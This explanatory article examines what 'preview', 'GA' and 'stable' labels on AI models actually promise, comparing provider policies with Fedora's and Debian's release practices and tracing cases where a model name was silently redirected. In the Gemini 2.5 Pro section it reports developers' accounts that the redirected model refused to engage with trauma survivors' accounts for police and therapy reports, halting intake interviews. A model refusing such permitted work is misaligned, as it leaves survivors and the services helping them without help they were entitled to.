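# What a "stable" or "generally available" label on an AI model should certify

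## Release labels on AI models and what they promise

AI companies release their models in stages, usually labelled experimental, preview, generally available (GA) or stable. A provider releases an experimental model mainly to collect reactions, with little or no commitment about how long it will last. People can already use a preview model, often just by signing up, but the provider keeps wider rights to change or withdraw it. The provider offers a GA model to all customers as supported for production use, meaning use in a live product or process that people depend on. "Stable" usually means that the provider does not intend to change the model behind a given name, though some providers use the word as a synonym for GA.

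Published definitions of "stable" and "generally available" deal mostly with how long a model will stay on sale and how much warning customers will get before it goes. Somebody choosing a model for an insurance helpdesk may take "stable" to mean that the maker tested the model against a set standard and it passed, but the definitions support very little of this.

### How a developer reaches a model

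The most basic part of an AI model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that it acquires in training and that determines how it turns an input into an output. A fixed version of a model is called a snapshot and normally has a dated or numbered name, such as `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`. Developers can also request plain `gpt-5-mini` from OpenAI, which is an alias that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. A program that uses the alias then gets a different model even though nobody has edited the program.

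Google's guide to the Gemini models describes "latest" aliases, which Google re-points with every new release, whether stable, preview or experimental. Google gives two weeks' warning by email if the change could break existing programs. According to the Gemini API changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` moved to a preview model on 21 January 2026 and to a generally available model on 19 May. Developers using that alias were therefore on a preview model for nearly four months, perhaps without intending to be.

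Developers do get confused about which model names a shutdown covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asked whether the coming shutdown covered only the dated snapshot or the alias as well. The question was reasonable, because in August 2026 the shutdown table on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed only the dated name. OpenAI had added the alias by November, so both shut down on 11 December.

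All of this concerns the API (application programming interface), through which a developer's program sends text to the provider's servers, specifies a model and receives an answer. Most other people use the same models through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the company picks the model and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. The API and the chat product have separate retirement schedules. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from the product on 13 February, and left the API unchanged. In October it gave API customers a shutdown date of 14 January 2027.

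Microsoft, Amazon and Google resell other companies' models on their cloud platforms, and each platform sets its own lifecycle stages and dates. Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on Foundry, its model catalogue, but OpenAI's own API keeps that snapshot until mid-January.

Users interact with the served system, which is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the serving software and hardware, the settings, the system prompt and the product code around them. A release label applies to a model name, which at best identifies a specific snapshot of the weights. The rest of the served system can change while the snapshot stays the same.

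### Promises, reports and certificates

A label can be a promise about what the provider will do, such as keeping a model running until a certain date. It can also be a report of what someone found when testing the model, or a certificate that someone checked a named property against a stated threshold and the model met it, so that others may rely on the result. These are easy to tell apart for a kettle. The two-year guarantee is a promise, a magazine's measured boiling times are a report, and the safety mark on the base is a certificate, because a kettle that fails the safety test does not get the mark.

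To work like the safety mark, a label needs a blocking test behind it, which stops the release if the model fails. Developers also run tracked tests, whose results they record, but a bad result on one of these doesn't stop the release by itself. Tracked results belong in a report, usually the model card or system card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model and what the model's limits are.

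A provider can keep its promises for a GA model that invents legal citations, as long as the model stays on sale for the full term and the servers stay up. A guarantee of service does not cover honesty, which means saying what one's own evidence or belief supports and admitting when one does not know. Honesty is also different from accuracy, which means being right. The guarantee also does not cover regressions, where a later version fails at something an earlier version did correctly.

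### What each provider undertakes

Google defines its labels more fully than most. A stable name points to one specific model, which "usually" does not change, and Google recommends such names for most production apps. Customers may use preview models in production, probably with tighter limits on how many requests they can send, and Google will give at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one. Experimental models are typically unsuitable for production and may disappear. Google treats stable and GA as the same stage. Its changelog describes two GA models from July 2026 as "stable, production-ready versions".

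Google also sells Gemini through Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, where the same launch stages apply to every product. A generally available (GA) product is open to all customers, ready for production and, where applicable, covered by a service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual commitment on matters such as uptime. Previews come with no SLA and no commitment to technical support, and Google Cloud's formal deprecation policy excludes anything that has not reached GA. In 2025 Google Cloud defined a stable model as one available and supported for production use, typically with a retirement date set from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement date was exactly one year after its release.

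Foundry has five stages: preview, GA, legacy, deprecated and retired. Microsoft's GA promise is the most concrete of any provider here. Microsoft promises that the weights and API are fixed, that security patches to the serving software do not affect outputs, and that the model normally runs for 18 months, closing to new customers after 12. A preview model's weights, serving software or API may change, and the model may never become GA. When a preview ends, customers cannot stay on it, and Microsoft either moves them to a replacement or cuts off their access.

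OpenAI's current scheme has three states (active, deprecated and shutdown), and a model counts as a preview if its name includes the word "preview". The label mainly affects how much notice customers get before a model is shut down. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image generators. Previews may get two weeks, so OpenAI advises against using them for business-critical work unless the customer can switch models quickly. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

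Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy classes models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. It has no preview stage, although one model is called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses experimental labels mainly for features. Its *Beta headers* page describes a switch that gives developers experimental features and new model capabilities before they join the standard API. On its *Claude Managed Agents* page, Anthropic promises a week's notice of breaking changes for one limited research preview. The company also promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. It says this keeps open the option of bringing old models back, but the promise does not oblige it to keep serving them.

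AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy covers models launched on Amazon's Bedrock platform from 7 September 2026. A model is active, legacy or at end of life. The legacy period serves as notice and lasts six months for most models and 45 days for others. New customers cannot adopt a legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Amazon lists the dates in the model's catalogue entry, which it calls a model card. The older policy, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, promised at least six months' notice for all models, so customers get less notice for models in the 45-day class.

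The table compares these terms. A dash means that the provider's published stage definitions contain no term on that point, though a customer's contract may still cover it.

| Provider and stage | Support and service level | Change to the model | Retirement | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, preview | No SLA or support commitment on Google Cloud | – | At least 2 weeks' notice | May serve in production; on Google Cloud, tests only unless Google states otherwise |
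| Google, stable or GA | Supported; SLA where applicable on Google Cloud | "Usually" none | About a year after release (Google Cloud, 2025) | Production |
| Microsoft Foundry, preview | – | Weights, serving software and API may change | Typically no sooner than 90 days after launch; 30 days' notice | Not recommended for production |
| Microsoft Foundry, GA | – | Weights and API fixed | Normally 18 months after launch; 60 days' notice | Production |
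| OpenAI, preview | – | – | Notice may be as short as 2 weeks | Not advised for business-critical work without a quick way out |
| OpenAI, GA | – | – | 6 months' notice; 3 for specialised and image models | No restriction by stage |
| Anthropic, active | "Fully supported" | – | Tentative "not sooner than" date; 60 days' notice | Recommended for use |
| AWS, active | – | – | "No sooner than" date for some models; 6 months' or 45 days' notice | No restriction by stage |

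Nearly every entry is a promise about what the provider will do later, including the notice periods, earliest retirement dates, fixed weights and service levels, so a customer has to wait to find out whether it holds. Google's entry on change includes the word "usually", which makes it closer to a forecast than a promise. The preview rows mostly list rights that the provider keeps, and the customer gets only a short notice period. The column on permitted use contains advice or permission about where to deploy the model.

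A few phrases come close to reporting a finding about the product. Microsoft calls its generally available (GA) models production-ready, and Google Cloud calls its GA products ready for production use. On a separate page about the models in its online services, such as the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft goes a little further and says GA models have "established reliability, support, and performance". The word "established" suggests that someone measured something, but Microsoft gives no test, figure or date that a reader could check.

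No provider makes its label depend on a model meeting a set threshold for a named property, such as accuracy on a class of tasks. The documents are useful for people who have to plan migrations, and developers report their tests in model cards. But the label reaches more people than the model card does, and it conveys only the provider's promise about dates.

### The same word at different companies

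Release labels have no common meaning, even as promises. Google's preview label is the clearest example. An unofficial copy of Google's model guide from 2025, *Gemini Models*, warned that preview models "may not be suitable for production use", but the current guide permits production use. Meanwhile, Google Cloud intends previews for test environments only, unless Google states otherwise. The Gemini guide may be where Google states otherwise, but a customer has to find both pages to work that out. The reason for the change is unclear. It may be relevant that every general-purpose Pro model of the Gemini 3 generation in the API has been a preview, so the old warning would have steered businesses away from Google's top tier for most of a year.

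On both of its pages, Microsoft advises against using previews in production, but its terms for withdrawing them differ. It gives 30 days' notice on Foundry and may give none in its online services. Cerebras, a chip company that also rents out models running on its hardware, by contrast recommends public previews for production. Under its *Preview Releases* guide, which covers features of its service, a public preview has a stable interface and comes with customer support and an SLA where the contract provides one. The guide's comparison of stages has identical entries for public preview and GA in every column. Microsoft's use of "preview" is closer to what Cerebras calls a private preview, an invitation-only stage without an SLA.

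One model can also have two labels at once. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 as active, which it defines as fully supported and recommended for use. Microsoft offers the same model in Microsoft 365 Copilot as a preview and leaves it off until an administrator turns it on. The stated reason is that Anthropic retains data from prompts and responses, and some of that data may leave the customer's region. The preview label therefore seems to reflect the terms of the offer more than the model's abilities.

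Providers also use the terms for the end of a model's life inconsistently. Anthropic calls a model "legacy" when it will get no more updates and might be deprecated in the future, while a legacy model at Amazon already has an end date. In Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, but in the data that Foundry's API returns, "Deprecated" means that the model no longer works and "Deprecating" means that it still does. Anthropic's definition of deprecated includes a retirement date, but Claude Mythos Preview has been deprecated since June 2026 and its retirement date has not been announced.

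### Notice periods in practice

Release labels are mostly promises, and Anthropic has kept its promise to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It announced four rounds of retirements between April and November 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. Notice close to the minimum has become the norm, whereas Claude Opus 3 had more than six months in 2025.

OpenAI's promise of six months' notice before shutting down a GA model was already in force in August 2026. On 14 October it notified customers that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no such reason in its list of deprecations. Users of GPT-4.5, a preview, also got three months' notice in the spring of 2025, so anyone who built on GPT-4o because it was past the preview stage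 got no extra notice.

The terms can also change. In August, OpenAI's three-month notice period covered only specialised variants of GA models. By November it also covered image generation models, and on 10 November OpenAI gave customers of `gpt-image-2` three months' notice. Earlier image models had received six months' notice in June. A published notice period has some value, but because the provider can change it after the purchase, a careful buyer would want it in a contract.

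Changes to a retirement date sometimes favour the customer. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### Gemini from preview to general availability

Google's changelog shows how one family of models moved through the stages. The table below gives dates for the Gemini API and leaves out image, audio and video models.

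| Model | First API release | Label at release | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Preview | Shut down 9 March 2026 without reaching GA |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Preview | Still a preview in October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview | Still a preview in October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Preview | GA on 7 May 2026 |
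| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | GA | Deprecated 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | GA | Deprecated 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | GA | On sale as stable in October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | GA | On sale as stable in October 2026 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved from preview to a supported release, as the labels imply a model will, and this took about two months. Gemini 3 Pro was still a preview when Google shut it down after 16 weeks. Google announced the shutdown on 26 February 2026, 11 days ahead, which is less than the two weeks' notice its guide now promises. It then redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview.

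Google labelled Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview but did not limit it to testers. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* (2026) reported that Google released it to consumers, developers and businesses at the same time, including ordinary users of the Gemini app. Google Cloud says previews last about six months on average. On 16 November, almost nine months after the release, Google Cloud still listed the model as `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` among those its customers could run.

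Businesses build on preview models despite the label. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer said a live system used the preview of 3.1 Flash-Lite as its core decision criterion. The customer said moving to the GA version was not simple because even small shifts in the outputs would be a serious risk, and asked when the preview would end. On the Gemini API, it ended on 25 May, 18 days after the GA version came out.

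From May 2026 onwards, new Flash models skipped the preview stage. Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were all GA on the day they entered the API. Google may well have tested these models longer in private, but the GA label is not evidence of that, because its definition does not require testing. The label did not guarantee long availability either. Google deprecated 3.7 Flash eight weeks after release and sent requests for it to 3.8 Flash, so the GA model lasted half as long on the Gemini API as the preview of Gemini 3 Pro had. On Google Cloud, 3.7 Flash was still available in mid-November.

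Google continued its new practice with the next generation of models. In November it released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon on Google Cloud, all as generally available (GA). On 23 November it added a version of Neon for defensive cybersecurity, which is available only to customers Google has approved for an access list. Google labelled this version GA too, although Google Cloud defines a GA product as open to all customers.

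## What a stable release means in software engineering

Software developers used labels such as "beta" and "stable" for decades before AI companies adopted them. The labels have never had one fixed meaning in software either. Many small projects call a version stable when the maintainer is happy with it. Others publish criteria, test against them and meet to decide whether to release the version. The Fedora Project, which makes the free operating system Fedora Linux, does all of this in public, partly to reduce "gut level" decisions about whether a version is ready.

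### From alpha to general availability

An alpha release is an early, often incomplete version for developers and willing testers. A beta normally has all the planned features, and a wider group tests it to find the remaining faults. A release candidate (RC) is a finished, installable copy of the software that the developers will ship as the generally available (GA) version unless somebody finds a serious enough defect.

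Developers try to ship the release candidate unchanged because test results apply only to the build that the testers used. If a developer adds a one-line improvement to the printing menu after a week of testing, customers get a build that nobody has tested. The change is probably harmless, but one-line changes sometimes break things. At this stage, teams therefore fix only blocking defects. After each fix, they make a new candidate and repeat at least the tests that the fix could affect.

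Fedora enforces this with a freeze. Once the freeze begins, a new version of a component can enter the release only if it fixes a bug the project has classed as a blocker or granted an exception. Fedora no longer has an alpha stage and has turned the old alpha criteria into basic criteria, which it aims to apply automatically to every nightly build it publishes.

### How Fedora decides

The Fedora Project sets concrete criteria for a final release. The web browser, the file manager and nine other kinds of default application must start and pass a basic test. Printing must work on at least one printer with each of two drivers. Many criteria link to a written test procedure, although for several the procedure is listed only as "missing". The project counts "mostly met" items as incomplete.

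Under the Fedora Project's *Release validation test plan*, testers download a candidate, run the published test cases and enter the results on wiki pages. Anyone can propose a bug as a blocker. Under the project's blocker rules, people from quality assurance, development and release engineering decide together whether the bug violates a release criterion. A few faults do not need this review, such as an installation image that will not boot at all or a default desktop background that repeats one from the last two releases.

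The Fedora Project makes the final decision at a go/no-go meeting. Quality assurance approves the release if testers have completed all the required tests and no accepted blocker is still open. The project says there is "no room for discretion in this determination". If the candidate fails, the release is delayed by a week. If it passes, the three groups declare it "gold", and no later test result can reverse that.

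On 16 April 2026, the Fedora Project refused to release a candidate for Fedora 44, with four accepted blockers outstanding. Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) gives the reasons bug by bug. One of the four crashed the installer only some of the time, but the group accepted it as a blocker because it had 31 open reports. The group rejected a graphics fault as a blocker because it seemed to affect only one model of Dell laptop. It also rejected a wireless fault with a single known report, after somebody at the meeting said the same chip was working fine. The vote on a bug that gave a ThinkPad a black screen at the password prompt split four to four, and the group put off the decision.

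By the following week there were three candidates. According to Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026), the group accepted two more security problems as blockers, and only RC-1.7 had fixes for both. One fix was a Firefox update covering 271 security issues of unknown severity, and the group thought it more sensible to assume that at least one was important than that none were. The group waived the two remaining blockers until Fedora 45 and approved RC-1.7 for release on 28 April. Fedora's rules allow a waiver when somebody proposes a blocker within five days of the meeting, or when developers cannot practically fix it in a reasonable time.

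So Fedora's release decisions involve more discretion than the rules suggest. The testers had not covered some advanced storage set-ups, because Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, had lost an employee, and nobody had tested installation alongside Windows 11. The people at the meeting called the coverage acceptable anyway. No official representative of release engineering was there, so two other people stood in. The Fedora Project also openly ranks its target date above quality. But anyone can read which blockers it waived and why, which is much more than a customer can learn from the word "stable" on an AI model.

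The criteria do delay releases. Linuxiac's *Fedora Linux 45 Delayed Again, New Release Date Set for November 3* (2026) reported that Fedora 45 missed its first date of 20 October 2026 and that another candidate was rejected at a meeting on 22 October. Five days later, one accepted blocker was still open, a fault that could stop certain encrypted disks from starting up. The Fedora Project (2026) announced the release on 4 November, about two weeks late.

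Debian, another free operating system, calls one of its versions "stable". New versions of its packages (the separate programs and components) first enter a collection called unstable. After some days, they move to one called testing if they introduce no new release-critical bugs. Debian's developers eventually freeze testing, fix or remove packages that still have such bugs, and publish the result as stable. After that, they change it only to fix security problems and other important faults.

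### Version numbers, regression tests and readiness reviews

Semantic versioning is a way of numbering software that other programs depend on. A version has three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The developer raises the first number for a change that could break programs written for the previous version, the second for a new feature that breaks nothing, and the third for a bug fix that breaks nothing. A program that works with 2.4.1 should therefore work with 2.5.0 but may fail with 3.0.0. Developers make no such promise for versions that start with zero.

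A version number can show whether a release breaks compatibility only if the developer has first declared a public interface. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a change breaks it. AI models have similar-looking version numbers, but these don't indicate compatibility. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, customers could not tell from the new number whether their prompts would still work.

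A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after each change to check that what used to work still does. If a customer reports that invoices dated 29 February crash an accounting program, a developer writes a test with such an invoice, confirms that it fails, fixes the program and permanently adds the test to the suite. Each test has one expected result, so a failure usually means that the latest change broke something.

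Software can pass all its tests and still fail when a million people use it. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, do a production readiness review before taking responsibility for a service. They check things like its capacity, its dependence on other services, whether the monitoring would detect a failure, and what the person on call would do about one. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* explains that the company also set up a team to advise on the technical side of launches because good programmers may not know the pitfalls of launching to millions of users. A chatbot could do well in such a review even if many of its answers were wrong, as long as it replied quickly and recovered from a crashed server.

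### Releasing to a few users first

In a canary release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users for a limited time and compares it with the old version, which everyone else still has. If the new version does worse, the team withdraws it. Otherwise, the team gives it to more users. Google's *Canarying Releases* justifies this on the grounds that tests probably don't cover every scenario and that a test environment is never identical to the real one. In Google's experience, changes to programs or their configuration set off most incidents.

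Suppose a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If everyone gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target for any service. A service's error budget sets how much failure is tolerable. If a team aims for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. When the budget runs out, the team normally stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. With steady traffic and no other failures, a version that fails 20% of requests would use up the month's budget in 3.6 hours if it received all traffic, and in 72 hours if it were a canary receiving 5%.

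A soak period is the time a new version must run without trouble before the team continues the rollout. Some faults take a while to appear, as when a program slowly fills up a computer's memory. Others typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary release at three in the morning would probably not reveal them. A longer soak period slows releases, so a team that releases every day cannot watch each version for a week.

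Rollback means going back to the previous version. *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's software website, describes it as routing users back to the old version until the developers have fixed the problem. This works only if the old version is still available. Google's engineers also want builds to be reproducible, so that the same source code gives the same product this week as last week.

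### Where the analogy with AI models breaks down

Much of this depends on a written specification. Fedora's testers can tell whether printing works because the printed page should match the preview. Nobody could write down the correct response to every chatbot request, and some requests, such as help with a condolence letter, have no single correct response. But developers can specify some of a model's behaviour, for instance that its code must pass certain tests or that it must not invent court cases.

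Fedora doesn't have a complete specification either. It calls its disk layout criterion a "huge catch-all", and it judges faults in the desktop panel by whether a typical user or reviewer would get "a really bad first impression". A project can therefore have blocking criteria without a complete specification, but somebody has to settle the unclear cases and write down the decision.

Ordinary tests also assume that the same input will produce the same output. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a model invents a citation in 1% of its answers to a legal question, a tester would have to ask it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen. A regression test for a model therefore has to measure how often the model answers well, and the developer has to decide how large a drop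 counts as a regression.

Canary releases already compare rates, so randomness is less of a problem for them, but the metrics they compare can miss false answers. For its example service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times, and a confident false answer can have a normal response time and a success code. To find such answers in a canary, the developer needs some way to grade the model's output.

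The assumption that developers can find a fault and fix it causes the most trouble when applied to AI models. When an installer crashes, a programmer can usually find the responsible lines and change them without touching the rest. Debian can also leave a faulty package out. A language model has no separate package for legal citations that its developer could remove. The developer can train the model further to reduce the fault, but this may also change its answers to unrelated questions, so the retrained model is a new candidate that needs all the tests again. Large conventional systems, however, can also fail in ways that are hard to trace to one cause. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component fails, beginning with a day in 2019 when people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps.

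A model with a stable label is also harder to repair after release. Fedora can put its schedule first because it can send out bug fixes later, and its criterion on serious security bugs exempts those that an update can fix. A provider that has promised not to change a snapshot cannot repair the weights under the same name. It can add a filter, change the system prompt or move customers to another snapshot, but the fault stays in the old one. A test that can block release is therefore more valuable for a fixed model than for an operating system.

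| Practice | What it depends on | Does it work for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping the release candidate unchanged | An exact copy of what the testers used | Yes for the weights; the rest of the served system needs freezing too |
| Published blocking criteria | Thresholds, and people to judge unclear cases | Yes, for named properties |
| Semantic versioning | A declared interface | For the format of requests, but hardly for the content of answers |
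| Regression suite | Known, repeatable results | Only with repeated runs and a minimum pass rate |
| Production readiness review | Knowledge of how the service runs | Yes, but it says little about the answers |
| Canary release and soak period | A sign of failure in live use | Yes, if somebody grades the answers |
| Error budget | Failures that a team can count | Yes for outages; wrong answers are harder to count |
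| Rollback | An old version that still runs | Yes, while the provider keeps the old model ready to serve |

### The ML Test Score

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google tried to apply these practices to machine learning (ML) in *The ML Test Score*. They focused on systems that learn from labelled examples and retrain continually, such as those that predict which adverts people will click on. Nobody can fully specify such a system's behaviour in advance because it depends on the training data, so the rubric covers the data and the trained model as well as the code.

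"The ML Test Score" has 28 tests, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One checks whether the model is good enough for every important group of cases, since a 1% gain in overall accuracy can hide a 50% drop in one country. Another requires an automatic check that can block a poor model before it reaches users. Others cover canary releases and rollback.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point for a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The points in each group are then added up, and the final score is the lowest of the four totals:

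score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

The maximum score is 7. Only the lowest total counts, so a team cannot make up for poor monitoring with excellent data checks. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1, which means its system may have "serious holes in reliability". A score above 3 and up to 5 is appropriate for mission-critical systems, and anything higher is exceptional.

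Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One of the least used tests checked that a model gets the same input values in live use as in training, even though mismatches had caused problems for many teams. One speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed after a long pause that it had work to do.

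The score measures how thoroughly a team tests, and the team decides how good the model must be. The rubric mentions an error rate below 5% for a particular group of cases, but only as an example. Two systems could therefore both score 5 and have very different error rates.

It also fits chatbots less well than click prediction. An advertising system soon records whether somebody clicked, but a chatbot's developer may never learn whether an answer was right. Even in 2017, teams that couldn't easily get labels had trouble measuring quality. The tests on infrastructure and monitoring transfer more easily. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) has since applied blocking thresholds to successive versions of a language-model application.

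### What the label certifies in ordinary software

In a project with published criteria, such as Fedora or Debian, users can take a stable label to mean roughly this:

- The project checked the release against its published rules before calling it stable.
- The release has no known defect that the project treats as blocking, except for any that it has waived.
- The developers will avoid disruptive changes and will supply important fixes while they support the release.

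The label has never certified the following:

- **Freedom from bugs.** Fedora 44 went out with two bugs that the project itself had accepted as blockers.
- **Freedom from security holes.** Fedora's criterion covers only the ones that somebody has already found.
- **Success on every computer.** Fedora may decide that a fault on one model of laptop affects too few people to hold up the release.
- **Fitness for a particular job.** Free software licences commonly disclaim any such warranty, so a hospital that installs a stable operating system still has to test it with its own equipment.

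## Whether a labelled model stays the same

Fedora ships the exact copy that its testers used. Most customers of an AI model get only a name to put in their requests, and providers have kept a name while changing the model behind it, for generally available (GA) models as well as previews.

### What "the same model" can mean

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if they have the same weights. A customer can check this only if the developer publishes the weights, as Meta does for its Llama models.

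Two models can also be the same in the sense that they are equally likely to give any particular answer to any prompt, even though each model's wording varies from one run to the next. Their output distributions are the same if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y, where P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are the probabilities that the first and second models give answer y to prompt x.

Most customers just want the same results on their own tasks. An insurer that uses a model to route claims wants it to keep choosing the right department, but probably doesn't mind if the explanations get a little longer.

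The same weights can give different results, because results also depend on the system that serves the model. Meta designed Llama 4 Scout to read up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of public information about the models, Cloudflare initially limited it to 131,000 tokens and Amazon's Bedrock platform to 3.5 million. A customer could have Scout read a 500,000-token case file all at once on Bedrock but not on Cloudflare.

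The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words vary slightly even when nobody has deliberately changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities of the first word of its reply fluctuated around an average. They attribute such fluctuations to differences between machines and to the other requests a server processes at the same time. Anyone testing whether a model has changed therefore has to distinguish a change from this normal variation.

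### The Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect

Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in the Gemini API on 4 April 2025. The date in the name suggested a fixed snapshot. On 6 May, Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and began answering requests for the March name with the May model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the change the same day, promising better coding and telling developers that "no action is required" to use the improved model. According to Google's changelog, both preview names began redirecting to the new stable model, `gemini-2.5-pro`, on 26 June. A program that requested the March name throughout therefore used three different models in 12 weeks.

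In a long thread on Google's forum called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers accused Google of switching the model silently. Google did announce the switch publicly, but it gave them no time to test the new model first. One developer's in-house tests were now "consistently failing in lots of cases", and responses took much longer. Another spent hours looking for a bug in their own code before noticing that the API's response named the May model.

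One developer thought the May model followed instructions better than the March model, but another thought it was worse at this in long conversations. The thread's best evidence of a decline comes from a public benchmark of how well models remember long works of fiction. Google had not redirected a separate experimental name for the March model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, so the benchmark could still compare the two models. The experimental name kept its high score, about 90% at 120,000 tokens, according to the developer who reported the comparison. The two preview names now had nearly identical, lower scores.

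Some developers then checked what Google was serving on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and compared the text, probabilities and token counts they got under the March and May names. The results were completely different, so the March name apparently still led to the March model there. For a time, the same dated name led to different models on Vertex AI and the Gemini API.

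The most serious complaint came from the developer of an app that turned the accounts of survivors of rape and other trauma into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developer wrote that the May model refused to engage with these accounts even with every safety filter turned off. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* appears to cover the same case. The developer Jack Darcy had heard from users who got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. He said that InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, had also stopped working. These are the developers' own accounts, and they don't include a count of refusals before and after the switch. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the cause.

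Two people who replied to the app's developer pointed to the preview label. One sympathised but conceded that the preview policy technically allowed the switch. The other thought the model was meant only for feedback and testing. Both had a point about what Google had promised, but a survivor halfway through an interview would probably never have seen the label.

Google replied to the main thread after eight days, thanking the developers and promising to take their feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" into account. The reply did not settle whether a dated name would stay fixed in future, and weeks later a developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* was still asking. Google gave three weeks' notice in its changelog before redirecting the May name in June. Even so, a paying customer who noticed worse answers after the switch had to ask on the forum, in *Has version 05-06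 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, whether Google had changed the model.

### The gemini-3.7-flash rerouting

The models that Google replaced in 2025 were previews, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was generally available from its release on 13 August 2026. That day, Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded that the model had no announced shutdown date and an introductory price that would last until the end of December. On 8 October, Google deprecated the model and rerouted requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. It also rerouted `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning of either change, though Google may have emailed customers.

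Google writes in its model guide that "stable models usually don't change", but after eight weeks it pointed the name Gemini 3.7 Flash to a different model. Even if the original model never changed, customers' programs request it by name, so customers get a different one. The word "usually" allows for such exceptions.

Because of the reroute, a program could switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash without its owner noticing. If Google had returned an error instead, the program would have stopped and somebody would have looked into it. Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash as its most intelligent Flash model, and it may well be better for most of these customers, but they can't tell from the changelog whether it is better at their own tasks.

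Customers of a reseller may be even less likely to find out. After Google redirected the Gemini 3 Pro preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and resells access to models, still offered a model called `gemini-3-pro`. A developer ran benchmarks on it, suspected that it was 3.1 Pro, and asked on Vercel's forum, *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* Vercel replied that many customers had been relying on the old model.

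Sometimes the naming scheme makes it hard to ask for a fixed version. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists the aliases that automatically move to the newest stable version, next to the version each one currently points to. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the alias is `gemini-2.0-flash` and the version is `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, so a customer can choose between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alias and the version are both listed as `gemini-2.5-pro`.

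### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

A developer can also test one version and release another. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported an Elo score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that rates models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released for download.

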